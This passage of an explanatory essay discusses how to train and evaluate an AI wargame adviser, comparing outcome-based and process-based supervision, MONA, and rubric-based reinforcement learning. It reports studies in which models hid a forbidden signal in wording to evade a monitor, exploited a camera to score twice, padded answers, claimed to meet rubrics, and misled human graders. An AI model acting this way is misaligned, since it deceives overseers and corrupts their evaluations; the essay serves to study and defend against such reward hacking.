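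Suppose half of a set of proofs have the right answer, the steps predict the answer 98 percent of the time, and the checker's verdicts are 95 percent accurate. Then A is 1, B is 0.29 and C is 0.14, so the checker's reasoning must contain at least 0.57 bits about the steps. In the earlier example, sound advice wins six wargames in ten and unsound advice wins four. Even a perfect judge of the advice would predict the winner only 60 percent of the time, so B and C are both 0.97. The minimum is then below zero, so the theory guarantees nothing. Training on wins might still teach an adviser to reason well, but it can't be relied on to do so.

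Distance from the result makes the problem worse. Emadi (2026), in *The Critical Horizon*, proves that under certain assumptions, the evidence a final result gives about an earlier step shrinks exponentially with the number of steps in between. In simplified form, the furthest step that final results can be used to judge is

ln(n × s) / ln(1/k) steps before the end

where n is the number of results, s is the strength of the original signal and k is the share of it that survives each step. In Emadi's example of a factory with 10,000 test wafers, s is 0.2 and k is 0.85, which gives about 47 steps.

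A turn of a wargame probably blurs the effect of earlier decisions much more than that, because the opponent reacts and the umpires roll dice. If each turn halved the signal, 100 games would be enough to judge decisions made about four turns before the end, but judging the first turn of an eight-turn game would take about 640. Replaying the same position many times helps less than it seems to, because the results are correlated. With a correlation of 0.1 between replays, any number of them would give no more information than ten independent games.

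*Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) seems to reach the opposite conclusion, that learning from results needs at most moderately more data than learning from steps. The proof assumes that the data already cover the situations a better policy would lead to. Emadi replies that in long processes, the amount of data needed for such coverage grows exponentially. A wargame with a handful of recorded games is much closer to Emadi's case, though a simulator that plays millions of short games may not be.

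Emadi also shows that averaging the grades for steps can reward the wrong thing. If a recommendation depends on five claims that are each 90 percent likely to be true, the average is 90 percent, but the chance that all five are true is only 59 percent. The developer should multiply the scores of claims that all have to hold, which is how Lightman and colleagues scored a solution. Multiplying is too harsh when any one of several reasons would be enough by itself. The clerk's record of how the claims are linked shows which case applies.

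### Rewarding each move before its result is known

An adviser trained on wins gets credit for every earlier move that helped produce the win, including moves whose purpose nobody understood. Suppose the blockade adviser learns over many practice games to move fuel and repair crews from the port to the fleet on turns 5, 6 and 7. Each transfer looks harmless, but together they allow every ship to sail on turn 8, when nobody will need the port again. A grader who looks at one turn at a time may never notice the plan, but the training will still reinforce it.

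Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose a way to remove the incentive for such plans without having to detect them. The name stands for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. *Thoughts on process based supervision* treats it as a newer name for the idea that Stuhlmüller and Byun had promoted. The change is in what each move earns:

ordinary training: reward now + expected later rewards

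MONA: reward now + the overseer's approval

The overseer, who may be a person or a model, estimates how useful the move will be later without seeing its results. The adviser can still learn to plan ahead, but only in ways the overseer recognises as useful. A transfer on turn 5 gets no credit for the win on turn 8, so training reinforces the transfer only if the overseer judges it sensible on turn 5.

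In one of Farquhar and colleagues' experiments, a model had to rewrite a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accept or reject it using only the rewritten text. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while cash flow did so only 70 percent of the time. Under ordinary training, the model scored higher than it could have without using nationality, although a monitor found almost no mention of it. The model had learned to convey nationality through tone, describing a Welsh teacher's finances favourably and those of an otherwise identical English teacher with doubt. The model trained with MONA scored about as well as it could without knowing the nationality, and changing the nationality did not affect its decisions.

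The protection depends on keeping results out of the approval. When Farquhar and colleagues based the approval on what a fixed copy of the model went on to decide, the hidden signal came back. This conflicts with the advice to use replays when evaluating an adviser. A move's win rate over 200 replays is good evidence for a report, but using it as a training reward brings back the incentive that MONA removes. The blind grades are much better suited to training.

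MONA would not stop the adviser from sending the whole reserve on turn 8, because the win comes on that same turn and counts as an immediate reward. The developer would have to leave the win out of the reward and tell the overseer to judge each move as part of a campaign with no fixed end. The adviser would still have an incentive to gain the overseer's approval by persuasion.

The drawback is that the adviser won't learn good moves that its overseers can't appreciate in advance. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of "Move 37", which the Go program AlphaGo played against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Experts took it for a blunder and later recognised it as brilliant. Similarly, if a panel would have marked down Eurisko's swarm of small ships, training on its grades would have taught an adviser not to propose the swarm.

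An imperfect overseer may reduce performance much more. In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) used a toy problem from the original research in which an agent should push one box into a hole, but can score twice by blocking a camera. In the original data, ordinary training led to the exploit 91.5 percent of the time, while MONA with perfect approval never did and produced the intended behaviour 99.9 percent of the time. When Heath replaced the perfect approval with a trained model's estimates, the best version still never used the exploit, but it did what was intended only 11.9 percent of the time. Heath trained it for about 1,500 steps, compared with roughly a million in the original, so it may not have learned the task, which could also explain why it never used the exploit.

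Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the AI systems of early 2025, because they thought better monitoring would be enough. They made an exception for cases where even a few disguised failures would be intolerable and nobody trusts the monitor to catch them all. Advice on escalation in a nuclear crisis seems to be such a case.

### Supervising the procedure, not the description of it

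The earlier sections all grade the adviser's written description of how it reached its recommendation, and the faithfulness tests showed that this description can be wrong. Uesato and colleagues make the same point about their own experiment, writing that most of a model's reasoning happens in its internal activity and that the written steps need not represent it unless the system is strictly modular.

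Ought's version of process-based supervision is modular in this way. It breaks a task into smaller ones that each make sense alone, and people supervise each part. For example, to find out whether iron supplements are worth taking, a system could search for studies, ask the same questions about the quality of each one, discard those that fail, and combine the rest. Because the answer comes from these steps, people don't have to rely on the system's own account of how it reached the answer.

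For the blockade adviser, the developer could require separate answers to five questions before any recommendation:

- How many squadrons does Red have left?
- How likely is Red to counter-attack this turn?
- How likely is the convoy to arrive with six, nine and twelve escorts?
- What does Blue stand to lose later if the reserve is damaged?
- How likely are the allies to accept the risk?

A separate part of the system would then choose the number of escorts from the five answers alone, without seeing the briefing, the commander's remarks or the number of the last turn. If it recommended sending everything, the reason would have to be in the answers, where an officer could look for it. Each part could also have its own grade, so a wrong squadron count would no longer be mixed up with poor judgement about escorts.

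The loan experiment shows how this can fail. The part that made the decision saw only the rewritten application, just as the deciding part of the adviser would see only the five answers, yet training on results still led the rewritten application to convey the applicant's nationality. If the developer trains the whole adviser on wins, the answer about later losses may come to signal that this is the last turn, in wording no reader would notice. Each part therefore needs training on its own question. Numerical answers also leave less room for hidden signals than paragraphs do, though the difference between 80 and 81 percent could still carry one.

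A fixed list of questions can leave out something important. For example, if nobody asks about the weather, a storm cannot affect the advice. The designers can let the adviser propose extra questions, provided that a person approves each one before the recommending part sees the answer.

### When results are the better teacher

One argument for training on results is that it can reward good moves that no expert would have approved, such as Move 37. Results also take less work to collect. The outcome-based method of Uesato and colleagues needed only the final answer to each problem, while their process-based method needed a full written solution. Ought concedes that in computer vision and language processing, systems trained end to end on results replaced carefully structured ones and did much better. A developer with a fast simulator can also produce millions of wins and losses, so luck averages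 out.

But playing more games doesn't correct errors in the simulator. If its combat table overrates large escorts, an adviser trained on those games will learn to exploit that error. Uesato and colleagues suggest using outcome-based feedback where a reliable and complete measure of success exists, and process-based feedback elsewhere. Winning a wargame is not a reliable and complete measure of success, although some parts of an adviser's work do have one.

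Fuel calculations are one such part. Short-range forecasts are another, because the next turn shows whether Red counter-attacked and the developer can then score the forecast with the Brier penalty. The developer should train the forecasting part separately from the part that recommends moves. Otherwise the adviser could improve its score by recommending moves that make Red easier to predict, whether or not they help Blue.

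Expert approval in advance is most useful for choosing moves. Replays can then help choose among the moves the experts approved, as in Ought's compromise for the business adviser. The developer should keep the results of those replays out of the adviser's training.

Most military staffs will buy an adviser trained by someone else, but they can ask the supplier which simulator it was trained in and whether it learned from wins, from grades for its reasons, or from both. If it learned from wins in the simulator the staff use for their own exercises, its record there is poor evidence of how good its advice would be elsewhere.

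## How advisers learn to exploit the grading of reasons

An adviser trained on grades for its reasons may learn to reason better, but it may also learn wording that earns points without improving its advice. Researchers call the second result reward hacking. A system does this when it raises its training score without getting better at the task the score is meant to measure, whether or not it intends to cheat.

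The blockade adviser scored 9 of 21 points for its rationale on turn 8. Suppose that its developer trains it on the same rubric with a lenient AI grader, and that it then writes this:

> Send the whole reserve with the convoy. Red is down to two squadrons and probably won't counter-attack (80 percent). We compared other escort sizes, and twelve ships give the best protection. New intelligence could change this advice. The allies have not yet agreed.

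The lenient grader awards all 21 points. A strict grader would award 14, because the adviser never explains what is wrong with sending nine escorts and doesn't name a fact that would change its advice. The sentence about the allies is an improvement, but the move and the danger to the port are unchanged.

The evidence that training has this effect comes from medicine, science and general questions. None of the studies below involved a wargame, and most used models far smaller than a military staff would choose. But strategic advice, like medical advice, has no simple answer key, so a developer would have to rely on the same kind of rubrics and graders.

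### Weak and strong graders

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured how much of a model's apparent improvement comes from grading errors. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, on medical and science questions that each had their own rubric. Some runs used the cheap GPT-4o-mini as the grader, and others used GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) marked the answers with the same rubrics, but the training did not use its marks. GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel on 83 percent of medical items and 76 percent of science items, while GPT-OSS-120B agreed with it on 92 percent of both.

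Every 25 training steps, Mahmoud and colleagues looked at the points that the training grader had just begun to award, and calculated what share was wrong:

share wrongly credited = weight of new points that all three panel members reject / weight of all new points

| Training grader | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| Weak (GPT-4o-mini) | 39%, rising to 65% | 63%, rising to 75% |
| Strong (GPT-OSS-120B) | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

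These are shares of the new points, not of the whole score. Some of those points would be wrong even if the model had learned nothing, because an unreliable grader may reject an answer at one check and accept a similar one at the next. The scores are clearer evidence of exploitation, because the weak grader's scores rose sharply while the panel's scores for the same answers rose much less and then levelled off. On a separate medical test, the model trained with the weak grader did best at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, whereas the model trained with the strong grader was still improving at the end. Two larger versions of the model showed the same pattern of exploitation with the weak grader.

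Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 wrongly credited items into three kinds of error. The examples in the table translate them into strategic advice.

| Grading error | Share | What it could look like in a rationale |
|---|---|---|
| Credit for meeting part of a requirement | 36% | The item asks why twelve escorts are better than both fewer and more. The adviser compares twelve only with six. |
| Credit for something left unsaid | 35% | The item asks for a fact that would change the advice. The adviser writes that "the picture may change", and the grader fills in the fact. |
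| Credit for the right topic | 29% | The item asks how likely a counter-attack is. The adviser calls it "a serious concern". |

The weak grader made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the mix of error types was almost the same. Splitting joined requirements into separate items should prevent many errors of the first kind. Preventing the others requires a grader who insists on the exact claim, which is hard in strategy. The military planners who marked MA-Bench items often disagreed, so even a strong grader will probably award points that some experts would refuse.

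### When the rubric itself is the problem

A strong grader did not solve the problem. Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel of three judges compare answers from the untrained medical model with answers from the model trained with the strong grader. The judges preferred the trained model on 85.8 percent of questions when they had the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4 percent when they did not.

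On a scale from 1 to 7, training raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10, conciseness by 2.91 and overall quality by 1.02. The likely reason is that 90 percent of the rubrics' weight rewarded including something, and less than 9 percent rewarded being correct or leaving something out. The trained model met 42.5 percent of the items that rewarded inclusion, up from 27.6 percent, and slightly fewer of those that rewarded correctness or omission. Its answers grew longer and contained more false claims. Mahmoud and colleagues present this as a correlation and haven't tested whether different weights would prevent it.

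*A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) points out that when an item checks whether an answer advises the user to consult a healthcare provider, a standard disclaimer earns the point without any thought about the patient's safety. The military equivalent is an item that checks whether the rationale mentions the risk of escalation. An adviser could learn to end every recommendation with "this carries a risk of escalation", including a recommendation to strike first. Even without such training, Payne's models described dangers and then ignored them in their forecasts.

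A better item would require the adviser to state how likely escalation is, how much harm it would do, and how it changed the recommended move. The adviser might still learn to write "we chose a smaller strike to limit escalation" after choosing the strike for other reasons. The evaluator can catch this by raising the risk in the saved prompt and asking again to see whether the recommendation changes.

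### Higher scores and worse answers

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), a September study of clinical advice, found an even larger drop in quality. Training a small model, Qwen3-4B, on medical rubrics raised its coverage score from 26.6 to 32.1, while its appropriateness score fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Coverage measured how well its answers met detailed criteria like those it had trained on. Appropriateness used criteria that doctors wrote and the researchers kept out of training, such as whether the answer clearly states an emergency referral. An AI judge applied both sets of criteria.

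The trained model wrote four times as much as the untrained one. When a user wrote that their baby had a fever, the trained model replied with more than 10,000 characters and failed both of the doctors' criteria for the case. In another answer, the instruction to call 911 first appeared after 2,165 characters.

The researchers blame adding up points item by item, which lets a model make up for a missed decision with easy points on other items. They edited the untrained model's answers to 300 cases and graded them again. Naming another relevant item without analysing it raised the score by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9 points, about as much as a harmless rewording changed it. A blockade adviser graded on a 30-item rubric could similarly collect points for mentioning fuel, weather and port capacity while saying almost nothing about whether the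 reserve should sail.

The damage varied across the four subjects compared. Appropriateness fell by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but rose by 16.0 in writing. Strategic advice is probably closest to medicine, since in both a single decision matters more than everything else in the answer. Judges without a rubric are also an imperfect standard. Two of them preferred the untrained model in medicine, but in science one preferred it in 90 percent of pairs and the other in 1 percent.

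### Earning points by claiming to deserve them

Some models learn to write that they have met the grading criteria. In *OPD Before RL*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) first trained a model to imitate answers that a larger model had written with access to the rubric, then trained it further on rubric scores. By the end of training, 75 percent of its responses to science questions contained phrases about their own correctness, structure or length. When asked to derive a physics formula, it wrote that its answer was at least 7,000 words long and met the rubric criteria. The AI grader gave this response full marks, while another model's response, which set out the formula, scored 0.65.

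When the researchers told the same grader to give no credit for such claims alone, the first model's average score fell from 0.830 to 0.404. The score of the other model, which had learned from the larger model's feedback on its own drafts, fell only from 0.894 to 0.889. An adviser using this trick would write "this recommendation weighs all the alternatives and accounts for escalation" without doing either.

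### Persuading people

Human graders, including the overseers in MONA, can also be persuaded. In an early experiment, reported in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained small models on scores designed to imitate human approval, then had people check the answers. They had three minutes to check an answer about a long story and ten to check a computer program. Training raised approval by 6 to 14 percentage points but barely changed how often the models were right. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose from 41 to 65 percent and from 47 to 70 percent in two versions of the story task, and from 30 to 48 percent for programs. The models had learned to select or invent supporting evidence, and to write faulty programs that passed the simple tests people usually run.

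Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later found serious faults in this experiment and described them in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* The software had cut the stories so short that 86 to 88 percent of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The model that scored the answers was never given the stories. Training could therefore reward little except sounding right. When they fixed these faults in one of the three setups and used a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49 to 72 percent, and the reward hacking disappeared. They did not repeat the human checks, and they agree that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead.

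The corrected experiment is encouraging for developers who give their graders enough evidence. Like the faulty scoring model, a panel that sees an adviser's rationale without the briefing can judge only whether the reasons sound plausible.

Explanations can mislead people even when nobody has trained the model to persuade them. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) had 320 people use AI predictions to help them predict things such as whether a student would pass a course. Adding a neutral explanation made people follow the AI more often but no more accurately, because they also followed more of its wrong predictions. Extremely persuasive explanations increased reliance less than neutral ones did, perhaps because people distrusted the exaggerated language. An adviser trained on approval would probably learn to use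 a measured tone, since people rely on it more.

The people in that experiment weren't experts, but experts can also overrate an AI's plans. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025), 43 researchers each spent over 100 hours carrying out a research idea written by either an expert or an AI. Other experts then reviewed the results without knowing whether each idea came from a person or an AI. According to figures in *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories*, the AI ideas' average score for effectiveness fell from 6.00 before the work to 4.13 after it, while the human ideas' score went from 4.83 to 4.78. Nobody had trained the AI on these experts' opinions. A developer who did would reward plans for looking promising, so there is good reason to check an adviser's best-graded moves in replays.

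### Changing how the points add up

The clinical study tested several remedies on the same model. The table gives averages over three training runs.

| Training reward | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Items added up one by one | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| The same, with half the response limit | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Same items in groups, with credit only if the whole group holds | 33.8 | 34.9 |
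| Groups rewritten as broader requirements | 34.9 | 34.5 |
| The same, with a failure clause for each group | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| One overall mark for the whole list | 34.9 | 36.7 |

Length limits made answers 42 percent shorter, but appropriateness rose by only about one point and coverage fell. A cap like the one in MA-Bench is still useful for comparing advisers fairly, but it won't stop an adviser from learning to pad its rationale with easy points.

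Grouping the items recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness without rewording them. For the blockade adviser, one group could contain Red's strength, the chance of a counter-attack and the comparison of escort sizes. The adviser would get no credit for the first two unless it also made the comparison. Grouping takes some work before training begins, and very large groups leave the model with less to learn from. When the researchers put everything into one group, all the attempts at a question received the same score in about two-thirds of the sets.

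A failure clause names a mistake that cancels the whole group's credit, such as delaying urgent care. This is stricter than the negative items in MA-Bench, where a model can often win back the lost points elsewhere. The clauses added 2.3 points of appropriateness, which is within the variation between training runs. They did change the incentive before training, since adding a needless high-risk test to an answer now lowered the score by 5.8 points instead of raising it by 0.3. A clause for the blockade adviser could cancel the group's credit if the rationale treats the allies' consent as settled. Failure clauses can't catch mistakes that nobody thought to name. Developers should also avoid applying such penalties to the reasoning trace, because this can make the trace less revealing.

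None of these rewards brought appropriateness back to the untrained model's 54.1. Training the model to copy example answers, without any rubric reward, raised its coverage and brought its appropriateness to 66.3, though it did worse on two exam-style tests. A developer could try this kind of training with rationales written by good staff officers, but collecting enough of them would be expensive.

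### Better graders and changing criteria

Using a stronger grader is the best-supported way to reduce grading errors. In Mahmoud and colleagues' medical runs, replacing the weak grader with the strong one reduced the loss in overall quality from 2.26 points to 0.95 on the seven-point scale, and in science from 1.65 to 0.31. But stronger graders are more expensive, and training requires a grade for every attempt. In another set of experiments, the stronger grader cost 20 times as much per word as the weak one.

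*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), which reports those experiments, tested a defence that requires no extra grading. At each training step, the software ignores a random 30 to 50 percent of the rubric's items, so that no single trick raises the score every time. With half the items ignored, the largest model's late-training score from a stronger, unseen grader was 30.1 percent in medicine, compared with 28.2 without dropout, and 57.4 percent in science, compared with 50.4. But the method only slowed the decline. In science, the model's score still fell 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 without dropout. Ignoring 60 percent of the items was slightly worse than ignoring none. The method always keeps at least three items, so it would do little for a rubric as short as the blockade adviser's.

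Developers can also revise the rubric items. *MetaRubric* (2026) describes a method that does this during training, in response to the model's errors. In *Rubric Armor*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) repair the rubric before training. One AI writes a bad answer that earns full marks, another changes the rubric to catch it, and they repeat this for up to seven rounds per rubric. Training with the repaired rubrics gave the best results in 13 of 15 comparisons. A wargame staff can do something similar by giving an officer the rubric and an hour to write the worst advice that would pass it.

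Graders also need clear instructions. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) tells its AI judge to look at what a response does and not to treat the response's explanations as faithful. In their final comparison, Wang and colleagues made the grader quote the text that earned each point and then checked the quotations. This takes little effort and works well against empty claims of quality, but a grader can quote a false statement about Red's submarines as easily as a true one.

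The evidence for questioning by experts is less direct. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) asked people to judge AI answers to hard exam questions, half of which were wrong. People who saw only the answer accepted 60 percent of the right answers and 54 percent of the wrong ones. With an explanation in favour of the answer, they accepted 74 and 58 percent. With arguments both for and against, they accepted 68 and 47 percent. Each group had only 25 people, so the fall from 54 to 47 percent could easily be due to chance.

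*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) reports that training models through debate helps when an AI does the grading. An expert who asks "why not nine escorts?" might expose a weak rationale in the same way, but this takes a lot of time, and the MilBench models backed down readily when challenged. It is best to question the adviser on a small sample of turns and keep the results out of its training.

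### Grades that the adviser never trains on

Keeping some graders and criteria out of training makes it possible to see when an adviser is exploiting the others, though it doesn't prevent the exploitation. In the clinical study, the usual score showed only an improvement, while the doctors' criteria showed the damage. The hidden grader should come from a different company than the training grader, because a judge from the same model family found a smaller loss. The checks can be fairly small, since Mahmoud and colleagues used only 300 questions per subject for each one. But if the developer keeps adjusting the training until the hidden grades improve, those grades gradually become a target too.

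Hidden grades can also show when to stop training. Mahmoud and colleagues found another signal for this that needs no outside grader. They had the model write answers with the rubric in view, then measured how much less likely it would be to write the same answers without the rubric. This gap shrank as the model improved and stopped shrinking at about the time the panel's scores peaked. Measuring it requires access to the model's internal probabilities. Stopping early may not help much, though. When the clinical researchers repeated their medical training, appropriateness fell from 55.8 to 35.9 within the first 50 steps.

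### Warning signs

A staff that buys its adviser may never see the training, but it can run the old and new versions on the same saved positions. These changes should make an evaluator suspicious:

- **Grades for reasons rise while claim checks stay flat.** The new version scores 0.80 instead of 0.60, but its forecasts have the same Brier penalty and its moves do no better in replays.
- **The usual grader and a new one drift apart.** A constant gap may only mean that one is stricter. A growing gap suggests that the adviser has learned the usual grader's weaknesses.
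- **Experts prefer the old version when they read without the rubric.** They should compare pairs of rationales without knowing which version wrote which.
- **Rationales get longer and the recommendation comes later.** The evaluator can count the claims and the words before the first clear statement of the move.
- **The same risks appear in every rationale.** An adviser that mentions escalation when resupplying a lighthouse has probably learned that the word earns points.
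- **The adviser praises its own reasoning.** Phrases such as "all alternatives have been considered" are easy to search for.
- **Gains come only from items that ask for a mention.** The number of wrong moves stays the same or rises.
- **Graders accept more false claims.** The evaluator can plant a few claims that contradict the briefing in each batch and track how many the graders miss.

Any of these can have an innocent cause. A longer rationale may contain a comparison that the old one lacked, and claim-check scores may stay flat because there were too few forecasts. The evaluator should read about 20 of the rationales whose grades rose most to see what raised them. If it was mostly wording, the staff should keep using the old version of the adviser until the supplier has fixed the rubric and retrained the new one.
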